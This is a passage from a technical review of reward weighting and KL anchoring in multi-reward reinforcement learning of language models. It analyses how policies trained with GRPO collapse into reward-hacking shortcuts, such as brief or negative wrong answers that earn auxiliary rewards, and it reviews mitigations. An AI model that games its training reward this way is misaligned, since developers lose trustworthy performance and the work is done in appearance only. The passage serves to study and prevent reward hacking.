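| 1 correct, 3 brief, 4 neither | 0.5, 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 correct, 3 brief, 4 neither | 0.9, 0.1 | +2.61 | −0.17 | −0.52 |

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the brief wrong answers lose probability whenever the group contains a correct answer. But the penalty is so small that it takes about seven groups like the one in the last row to cancel the push toward brevity from one group like the one in the first row.

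Groups without a correct answer are common when the problems are hard. The two Qwen models in the brevity runs started with accuracies of 6.8% and 4.9%. If all problems were equally hard, 57% and 67% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. Variation in difficulty makes the actual shares larger.

The same cancellation can be useful on easy prompts. If all eight responses are correct and three are brief, the brief ones again get +1.29 at any weight, which teaches the policy to shorten solutions it already gets right.

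In two of the variants from the section on normalisation, the weight still scales the advantage. The first omits the division by the standard deviation, so a brief answer in the first group gets an advantage of $0.625\,w_A$, or about 0.06 at a weight of 0.1. The second, GDPO, normalises each term before multiplying it by its weight, so at the same weight the brief answer gets about a tenth of its usual advantage before the batch step. When Li and colleagues trained language models without the standard deviation, they used only equal weights, so their experiments do not show whether a small weight would be safe in that variant.

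### How large the primary weight has to be

Li and colleagues calculated the threshold in their three-behaviour model for the case where no response can earn both rewards. This threshold, shown in the table, is the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which training still ends in the primary-favouring behaviour. In the "good start", the primary-favouring behaviour begins with 85% of the probability and the auxiliary-favouring one with 5%. In the "bad start", they begin with 10% and 60% respectively.

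| Primary success rate ρ | Without standard deviation | GRPO, good start | GRPO, bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

An entry of 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe, while 0 means that even a ratio of 1 to 1,000 fails.

At high success rates, GRPO tolerates a wider range of weights than the expected reward would suggest. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even small gaps, so in a group with seven correct responses and one brief wrong one, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 even if its total is only slightly lower. At low success rates, two-valued groups dominate and this protection disappears. From the good start, no ratio down to 1 in 1,000 is safe when ρ is 0.2 or lower, and from the bad start, none is safe when ρ is 0.45 or lower.

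Some of these outcomes are clearly reward hacking, even when judged by the developer's own weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, trying to solve the problem has an expected reward of 0.18 and guessing has 0.1, yet GRPO still trains the model to guess.

When 10% of responses can earn both rewards, the required weight ratios look more manageable. If the policy starts with 45% primary-favouring and 5% auxiliary-favouring behaviour, the primary weight has to be about 1.1, 1.3, 2.0 and 3.9 times the auxiliary weight at success rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. GRPO can also settle on a mixture of the two behaviours, which maximising a linear reward would not favour. At ρ = 0.7 and a weight ratio of 0.9, the policy ends with 74% auxiliary-favouring and 26% primary-favouring behaviour.

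Li and colleagues conclude that no weight is safe for a dataset with some very hard prompts. However, this conclusion is based on numerical results for a policy that treats one prompt in isolation, whereas a language model shares its parameters across prompts. Guessing can spread from hard problems to easy ones, and reasoning can spread from easy problems to hard ones. The success rate can also rise during training, so whether a given weight is safe depends partly on whether the model learns to solve the problems before it learns to guess.

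### A 0.9 to 0.1 weighting in practice

Li and colleagues repeated the mathematics runs with 90% of the weight on correctness. The third column gives the resulting weighted sum on held-out problems, and the last gives the sum that the model trained on correctness alone would earn with the same weights:

| Run with 0.9/0.1 weights | Accuracy | Auxiliary reward earned | Weighted sum | Weighted sum after training on correctness alone |
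|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 15.5% | 99.6% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 2.7% | 99.9% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 4B, brevity | 20.0% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 4B, negative answers | 49.2% | 4.1% | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Three of the four runs collapsed. The larger model avoided the negative-answer shortcut but not the brevity one, where its responses again averaged 9 tokens.

The last two columns help distinguish a flawed objective from a failure to optimise it. With equal weights, the collapsed 4B brevity model earned more training reward than the correctness-only model, so the summed reward favoured the collapse. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the ranking is correct in every row, but three of the policies still ended well below a policy that the same model could have learned. Changing the weights corrected the objective in these runs, but GRPO failed to reach a good solution.

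A finer sweep on the 1.7B model varied the weight of the negative-answer reward from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2% to 3% accuracy, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone.

It is uncertain why the 4B model avoided collapse in one case. Before training, 0.5% of its answers were negative, while 1.1% were under the length limit. A rarer behaviour appears in fewer of the groups that lack a correct answer, which gives accuracy more time to rise. The 4B model also improved more when trained on correctness, reaching 50% accuracy. Rubric Dropout, which ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups, produced the same pattern. With the negative-answer reward, the 1.7B model collapsed and the 4B model kept an accuracy of 48.8%, but both collapsed with the brevity reward. The two successful 4B runs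 might still have collapsed later, since the 30B model in the same study tracked the correctness-only run for most of training before it collapsed.

### A length weight that hardly matters

Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the length reward for the opposite purpose. They wanted to see whether a lower weight would relax a 4,000-token limit and let DeepSeek-R1-7B recover accuracy. The weight on correctness stayed at 1. Results on AIME were:

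| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO, over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO, over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the length limit. With a weight of 0.25, only 5% exceeded it, although Liu and colleagues note that this is a clear increase over the other settings. GRPO's accuracy rose by 3.1 points across the sweep, which is about one more problem solved on a 30-problem test.

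Liu and colleagues attribute the weak response to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. They argue that the model will often maximise a much easier reward whatever its weight. The cancellation in two-valued groups could contribute under GRPO, but it can't fully explain the weak response, because GDPO preserves the weights and its response was almost as weak.

A simpler calculation explains much of the pattern. Under a plain sum with a correctness weight of 1, exceeding the limit increases the expected reward only if the extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by more than the length weight. This is impossible at a length weight of 1, and it requires a gain of more than 50 percentage points at 0.5 and more than 25 at 0.25. A model that already does well within 4,000 tokens can probably gain that much on only a few problems. A weight of 0.05 would require a gain of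 just over 5 points, but the sweep stopped at 0.25, so it does not show that weights are useless for relaxing the limit.

Average accuracy across all five benchmarks stayed between 67.8% and 69.3% in every run of the sweep, compared with 68.0% before training. The model could be both correct and reasonably brief on most of these problems, so the choice of weight mattered little.

### Weights that change during training

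A fixed weight has to suit both an early policy that rarely succeeds and a later one that often does. Adaptive methods adjust the weights as training proceeds. Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which Yuan and colleagues developed after diagnosing the mathematics run described earlier, tracks three statistics for each reward term $i$: a moving average $\mu_i$ of its score, the spread $\sigma_i$ of its scores within a batch, and the latest change $\Delta_i$ in the moving average. From these it computes

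$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \varepsilon}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the terms' moving averages and softplus$(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth function that is always positive. $S_i$ is large when a term lags behind the others, $V_i$ when its scores vary widely relative to their mean, and $P_i$ when it has stopped improving or is getting worse. The new weights are

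$$w_i = K\,\frac{a_i\, S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j a_j\, S_j V_j P_j}$$

for $K$ terms. The optional factors $a_i$ let a developer state that some terms matter more, and by default they all equal 1. The default settings are $\lambda = 1$ and $k_s = k_p = 5$, with new weights after every step.

In a hypothetical example, all scores are 0 or 1, format and length each have an average score of 0.9, and no term is changing. The table below shows how the weights then depend on accuracy. Its last two columns compare a response that is correct but earns neither the format nor the length reward with the shortcut, which is wrong but earns both.

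| Accuracy | Weight on accuracy | Weight on each other term | Total, only correct | Total, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.84 | 0.08 | 2.84 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 1.96 | 0.52 | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Fixed equal weights would always favor the shortcut by 2 to 1. AMRP reverses this while accuracy is low, then restores weight to the auxiliary terms as accuracy improves.

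The three signals overlap. For a 0-or-1 reward, $\sigma_i/\mu_i$ equals $\sqrt{(1-\mu_i)/\mu_i}$, so the volatility signal is another measure of how low the score is. In the first row of the example, the volatility signal triples the weight of accuracy relative to the other terms. The progress signal is weak by comparison. If the moving average rises by 0.02 in one step, $P_i$ falls by only about 7%.

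DRBO (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adjusts weights using a single statistic. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, one version raises the weights of low-scoring terms and the other raises the weights of terms that have recently improved most. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also replaces fixed weights with learned ones, and CTWA from the previous section adjusts weights by covariance. If a method passes its weighted sum to GRPO, adaptive weights cancel in two-valued groups just as fixed ones do. This includes AMRP, where even a weight of 0.08 gives the shortcut a full-sized advantage when no response in the group is correct.

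### Did adaptation help?

Yuan and colleagues compared these methods on the mathematics task. The scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are averages over three benchmarks:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
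| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, favouring recent gains | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP was the only method here that improved on the original model's accuracy, but it also had the lowest three-term average of any trained model, 8.6 points below fixed equal weights. If the three terms mattered equally, AMRP would have made the result worse. It counts as a success because accuracy matters more, and its weighted sum exceeds that of fixed equal weights once accuracy has more than about 51% of the total weight.

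The equal-weight average was therefore the wrong goal, and AMRP corrected it without a primary term being specified. It raised the weight on accuracy because accuracy lagged behind the other terms. On a task where the model is usually correct but rarely brief, the same rule would raise the weight on brevity.

The fixed weighting of 1.5 to 0.75 is not a strong test of fixed weights. With those weights, a response that is correct but earns no auxiliary reward gets 1.5, the same as the shortcut. A weighting such as 2 to 0.5 would have put the correct response clearly ahead, but Yuan and colleagues do not report a run with one. Without a run on accuracy alone, it is also unclear how much of AMRP's gain came from using the auxiliary rewards well and how much from nearly switching them off.

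The size of the gain is uncertain too. In one variant, Yuan and colleagues used the 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 ratio only as AMRP's starting weights. If the weights update after every step, as they do by default, the starting values affect only the first step. Yet this run reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the default, and the gap is probably due more to chance than to the starting weights. Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy to between 56.2% and 57.1%, which could also be mostly noise. Across the hyperparameter settings tested, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%, and the default scored highest. All of these results are far above the 37.5% from fixed equal weights, but several are close to the original model's 55.9%, so the evidence that AMRP prevented most of the damage is much stronger than the evidence that it improved the model.

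The choice of algorithm mattered almost as much. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, so both avoided most of the loss seen with GRPO. Adding AMRP raised accuracy to 57.2% and 57.8%, respectively.

On the question-answering task with citations, AMRP raised the average of correctness and citation quality from 51.0 to 59.1 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 59.2 to 75.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When one reward model graded three closely related qualities, AMRP improved each model by only about half a point.

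In Li and colleagues' brevity runs, the 1.7B and 4B models started with low accuracy and collapsed under fixed weights. Neither mathematics model did both. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost accuracy under fixed equal weights, but it started at 55.9%. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base started at 8.5%, but it improved to 15.9% with fixed equal weights and to 18.6% with AMRP. It is therefore unknown whether AMRP would help a weak model that collapses under fixed equal weights.

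### Do moving weights make training unstable?

Changing the weights during training changes the reward for the same response, so a rule that always raises the weight of the lagging term could send the policy back and forth. Suppose the policy chooses between a long correct response and a short wrong one. When brevity lags, its weight rises until the short response earns the higher total reward. The policy moves towards that response, correctness starts to lag, and the weight shifts back to correctness. If the weights adjust slowly, the policy might settle near the point where the two totals are equal and give each response about half the time, which is the false balance described in the first section.

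The algorithm affects how disruptive a change in reward weights is. GRPO applies the same weights to every response in a group, while under PPO each change makes the baseline network's predictions slightly out of date.

Yuan and colleagues found no sign of serious instability with AMRP. Updating the weights every one, two, four or eight steps gave accuracies between 58.3% and 60.7%, and the method also worked with PPO. AMRP's moving averages help by smoothing out noise from individual batches. But these runs are not a hard test of the back-and-forth case, because the mathematics rewards are mostly compatible. A correct answer can also be well formatted and within 3,000 tokens.

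Raising a weight can also have no effect, because a larger weight cannot reinforce a behaviour that the policy hardly ever samples. When Yuan and colleagues combined PPO with the version of DRBO that gives more weight to low-scoring terms, the format score ended at 2.4%, below the original 25.6%, even though format was the lowest-scoring of the three terms.

### When the lagging term is the flawed one

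Adaptive weighting treats a low score as a sign of neglect, but the reward may be impossible to satisfy on most prompts or may measure the wrong thing. The negative-answer reward is an extreme case. At the start of Li and colleagues' runs, the 1.7B model was correct 6.8% of the time and gave a negative answer 0.7% of the time. With those scores and no recent progress on either reward, AMRP's formula would start by giving the flawed negative-answer reward a weight of 1.55 and correctness a weight of 0.45, a ratio of more than 3 to 1.

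Once nearly every answer was negative, the formula would shift almost all the weight back to correctness. By then the policy might sample too few correct solutions to recover. Neither study tested this, but equal weights were already enough to cause a collapse.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP does not validate the rewards and that errors in a reward model can still spread through training. Their citation results may contain an example. On the ELI5 questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness score rose from 21.7 before training to 65.3 with AMRP. AMRP was actively promoting this term and an automatic evaluator produced the scores, so the rise could reflect either far more complete answers or exploitation of the evaluator. Human ratings of the answers would help to distinguish the two explanations.

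## Does anchoring to a reference model prevent the failure?

Unlike adaptive weights, a KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward scores, so it can discourage a shortcut that nobody foresaw. The penalty is larger for behaviour that the reference model is less likely to produce, whether or not that behaviour is good.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, let $R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)$ be the weighted sum. With a KL penalty, training maximises

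$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

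The first part does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. π\* multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Without the penalty, the best policy jumps from one behaviour to another when a weight crosses a threshold. With it, the change is smooth. Differentiating π\* shows that a small increase in $w_k$ changes the average of term $j$ at the rate

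$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_j]}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r_j, r_k)}{\beta}$$

In the choice between a long correct response and a short wrong one, with weights $w$ and $1-w$, suppose the reference model gives each half the time. At β = 0.1, moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the share of correct responses from 45% to 55%. At β = 0.01, the same change raises it from 12% to 88%. A mixture of 70% correct and 30% wrong responses, which no weight could make the unique optimum without anchoring, is optimal at β = 0.1 and $w$ = 0.542.

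### When a shortcut gets past the penalty

Suppose the reference model takes some shortcut with probability $q$, and the shortcut scores Δ more than every other response. Under the optimal policy, the odds of the shortcut are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

so it becomes more likely than everything else combined when

$$\beta < \frac{\Delta}{\ln\big((1-q)/q\big)}$$

For a one-in-a-million shortcut with a lead of 1, the logarithm is 13.8 and the threshold is about 0.072. The share of shortcut responses changes quickly around it:

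| β | Share of responses that take the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.08 | 21% |
| 0.06 | 94.5% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% |

The coefficient β must increase as the shortcut's reward lead grows. If a developer adds two more auxiliary terms and the same shortcut earns both, its lead becomes 3 and the threshold for β rises to 0.22. A β of 0.1, which previously held the shortcut to 2%, would then be too low to keep it from dominating. Multiplying all the reward weights by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

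### How GRPO changes the scale

GRPO standardises the total before the penalty comes in. In a group with only two reward levels, the size of the gap cancels, as in the previous section, so a smaller auxiliary weight does not help the anchor there either. If a share $p$ of a large group takes the shortcut and the other responses all score the same, the shortcut's lead in advantage is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

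This is never less than 2. Balancing it against the penalty at $p = 1/2$ gives a threshold coefficient of 2/13.8, or about 0.145, for the one-in-a-million shortcut, regardless of the size of its lead. *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient of 0.04, which is well below that threshold.

With raw rewards, adding reward terms weakens the effect of a fixed β. GRPO avoids this because it standardises the summed reward, however many terms it has. MO-GRPO instead standardises each term before summing, so with $K$ uncorrelated terms the spread of the advantages grows as $\sqrt{K}$ and a fixed β has less effect. GDPO's batch step removes this growth.

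These thresholds describe where training would settle with enough samples. A behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ appears in about one in 125,000 groups of eight samples, so a short run may never produce it. The shortcuts in the mathematics experiments were far more common than that.

### Two KL coefficients in the brevity experiments

The collapses that Li and colleagues reported are mostly no evidence against anchoring, because almost all of their runs had no KL penalty. The exceptions repeated the equal-weight average of correctness and one auxiliary reward with a penalty towards the original model, at β = 0.01 and β = 1. Accuracy per attempt on the held-out problems was:

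| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Average, no penalty | 11.9% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Average, β = 0.01 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| Average, β = 1 | 7.3% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Correctness alone, no penalty | 31.0% | 31.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

With the penalty weight β set to 0.01, at least 98.5% of responses earned the auxiliary reward, and the policies collapsed just as they had without a penalty. Raising β to 1 reduced that share to at most 2.5%, but the policies then learned almost no mathematics.

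The KL penalty was weak at a coefficient of 0.01 because the shortcuts were not rare enough under the reference model. A policy that always follows one behaviour has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is the behaviour's probability under the reference model. Before training, the 1.7B model gave a negative answer 0.7% of the time and a response under 200 tokens 2.4% of the time. The KL divergence is therefore at least 5.0 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for always giving a negative answer and at least 3.7 for always being brief. Multiplying these minimums by 0.01 gives penalties of about 0.05 and 0.04, much smaller than the shortcuts' lead of at least 2 in standardised reward.

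The large-group calculation above implies that the negative-answer shortcut should prevail at any β below about 0.4, but it can't locate the real threshold. For groups of eight, it predicts that negative answers would rise to about 7% at β = 1, while in the actual run they stayed at 0.7%. Either the penalty restrains a real network more than it does a two-option policy, or 500 steps were too few to reach the predicted level.

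The two coefficients differ by a factor of 100, and Li and colleagues tested no values in between. They also did not train on correctness alone with β = 1, which would show whether the anchor by itself prevents learning. Testing values from 0.03 to 0.5 might reveal one that permits reasoning and blocks the shortcut, or it might show that no value does both.

### What the penalty does to a flawed reward model

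Most research on anchoring concerns a single learned reward model rather than a sum. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement, the "gold" reward, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

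$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The true reward rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The decline came later with larger proxy models.

A KL penalty could stop the policy near the peak of this curve. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. This fits the formula for π\*, the policy with the highest possible *proxy* reward for its divergence. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same gold reward curve, much as stopping the run would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. A penalty that stops training early may still be useful to a developer who has no gold reward to monitor.

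*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that KL divergence is a poor measure of how hard a policy has been optimised. Picking the best of $n$ samples reaches the same gold reward with much less divergence than reinforcement learning does. A policy can increase its divergence through changes in style that affect no reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour considerably and add little divergence.

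The same curve describes methods such as DPO that train directly on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, with about half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

How much divergence a policy can afford depends on how much its reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a ceiling on the gain in true reward for an idealised setting in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ:

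$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise the highest possible gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats. With $p = 1$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain by about 10%.

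Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-logarithmic form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The bound concerns errors from limited data, so it does not apply to a length check, which measures length exactly however much the policy exploits it.

### When the error has a heavy tail

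Keeping the KL divergence from the reference model small does not always prevent reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the training reward as the sum of true value and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference model.

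The construction is simple. Choose a high cut-off $t$ and raise the probability of responses that score above it to $1/t$. Those responses then add at least $t \times 1/t = 1$ to the average reward. The cost depends on how rare they were:

| Cut-off $t$ | New probability | KL if the old probability was $t^{-3}$ | KL if it was $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

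With the power-law tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no divergence from the reference model by producing more and more extreme responses less and less often, whereas with the exponential tail this still requires a divergence of about one nat.

By contrast, if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as β shrinks towards zero. They tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using tens of thousands of random token sequences and responses written by Llama 7B-chat, and found mostly light ones. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

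Heavy tails probably don't explain the collapses in earlier sections, because the rewards for passing tests, following a format and staying within a length limit all have a maximum, and a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. A summed reward could have one if it includes an uncapped ratio, such as a program's speedup over a reference solution. Capping the ratio would remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as with trading profits.

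Their reassuring result doesn't apply to a sum of reward terms either, because it requires the error to be independent of true value. They suspect that this assumption fails even for single reward models, since Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. It clearly fails for correctness and brevity, because the policy earns the brevity point by cutting the reasoning that correctness requires.

### Measuring the distance differently

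*Correlated Proxies* still anchors the policy to a reference, but measures the distance between them by comparing their *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies choose in each situation. This can understate the difference between them, because an agent that departs from the reference in a single early decision may spend the rest of the task in situations the reference never reaches. The choice of measure matters less for single responses, because the situation is just the text so far and the probability of a complete response already reflects every earlier choice.

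The method also replaces KL with the χ² divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

which punishes rare behaviour much more. If a policy takes a one-in-a-million shortcut 1% of the time, its KL divergence is 0.08 and its χ² divergence is about 100. In the power-law example above, the χ² cost of the construction is roughly $t$, so it grows as the KL cost vanishes. More generally, the average reward cannot rise above the reference model's by more than the reward's standard deviation under that model times the square root of χ². So a limit on χ² rules out the heavy-tailed exploit whenever that standard deviation is finite.

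A second network, trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, estimates the divergence. In each of several benchmark environments for reward hacking, penalising divergence between occupancy measures gave a higher true reward than penalising divergence between action distributions, and χ² was less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient. Each environment had one proxy reward. If the reference model already guesses 2% of the time, a policy that guesses half the time would still incur a fairly small penalty, with a χ² of about 12.

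### Recipes that drop the anchor or move it

Many developers now train without a KL penalty when a program can check the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that have dropped the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result. The Kimi team kept it for stability. Where a penalty remains, it can be very weak; the one in GDPO's mathematics runs was 80 times weaker than *DeepSeekMath*'s.

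A compromise is to reset the reference. Every so many steps, the current policy becomes the new reference model and training continues. If each stage reached its optimum, the policy after $i$ stages would be

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp\Big(\frac{i R}{\beta}\Big)$$

which is also the optimum for a single run with coefficient $\beta/i$. By this formula, resets only postpone the takeover. With β = 1, the one-in-a-million shortcut with a lead of 1 would pass 50% in the fourteenth stage.

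In practice, resets did something that a smaller β did not. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with one learned reward model for training and a larger one as the judge. The table gives how often the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
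| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, none of a range of fixed coefficients matched the run with resets. The proposed explanation is that long training within each stage lets the policy settle where small parameter changes hardly affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. On a second task, with preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models and worse for the other two.

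All these experiments used a single reward. With a sum of rewards, the timing of a reset would matter more. If the policy had already started to guess when it became the new reference model, the next stage of training would discourage it from moving away from that behavior.

### Penalising sharp optima

*Gradient regularisation* has no reference model. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the training objective:

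$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\, \|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

where φ stands for the parameters and γ sets the strength. The update takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient as usual.
2. Shift the parameters slightly along it and compute the gradient again on the same responses.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to steer towards parameters where the gradient is shorter.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that two nearly identical responses should have nearly the same true value. If the reward scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong, so a policy on a narrow peak of the reward is probably exploiting an error. Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not hold for text, so the evidence for language models comes from the experiments. The extra computation is small, since in one set-up an update took 150 milliseconds instead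 of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

One of their experiments added two reward terms, for the correct answer and the right format, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In another, a small language model judged correctness instead. The AlpacaFarm row is a general instruction-following task with a learned reward model. Figures are accuracy for GSM8K and win rate for AlpacaFarm:

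| Task and model | Reward | Before | No regulariser | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.5B | Correctness + format | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | Correctness + format | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | Model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | Model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | Learned reward model | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

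With the two rule-based reward terms, the unregularised 0.5B policy concentrated on format. Gradient regularisation scored slightly lower on format but 4 points higher on accuracy, a clear difference over three repetitions. The KL penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points. A smaller KL coefficient would presumably have lowered it less, since a coefficient of zero is the unregularised run. When the policy could fool the judge with stray brackets and invented tags, the KL penalty worked much better than no regularisation, and gradient regularisation worked better still.

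The two-term result is encouraging, but the test was mild. Accuracy rose from 3% to 52% even without a regulariser, so there was no collapse to prevent. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may favour optima that are flat and wrong. A model that gives only a bare guess could be at one of these optima. It would still earn the brevity point after almost any small change to its parameters, and once every response is brief, the brevity gradient is zero and the regulariser has nothing to penalise. The 200-token reward would be a much harder test of the method.

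### Restricting the direction of the update

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the parameters moved in a clean run and in one where the model learned to hack the reward. For each weight matrix, it measures how closely the main directions of change at steps 20 and 80 matched, with 1 meaning identical directions. The average was about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where some layers fell below 0.1.

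Their remedy begins with a short phase of supervised training on clean data. They find the few directions in which this phase changed each weight matrix most, and during reinforcement learning they keep only the part of the gradient along those directions. The number of directions kept is the *rank*.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on 24,379 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. All the runs, including the baselines, had a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole. Sharpness-aware minimisation is an older method that also seeks flat optima.

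| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
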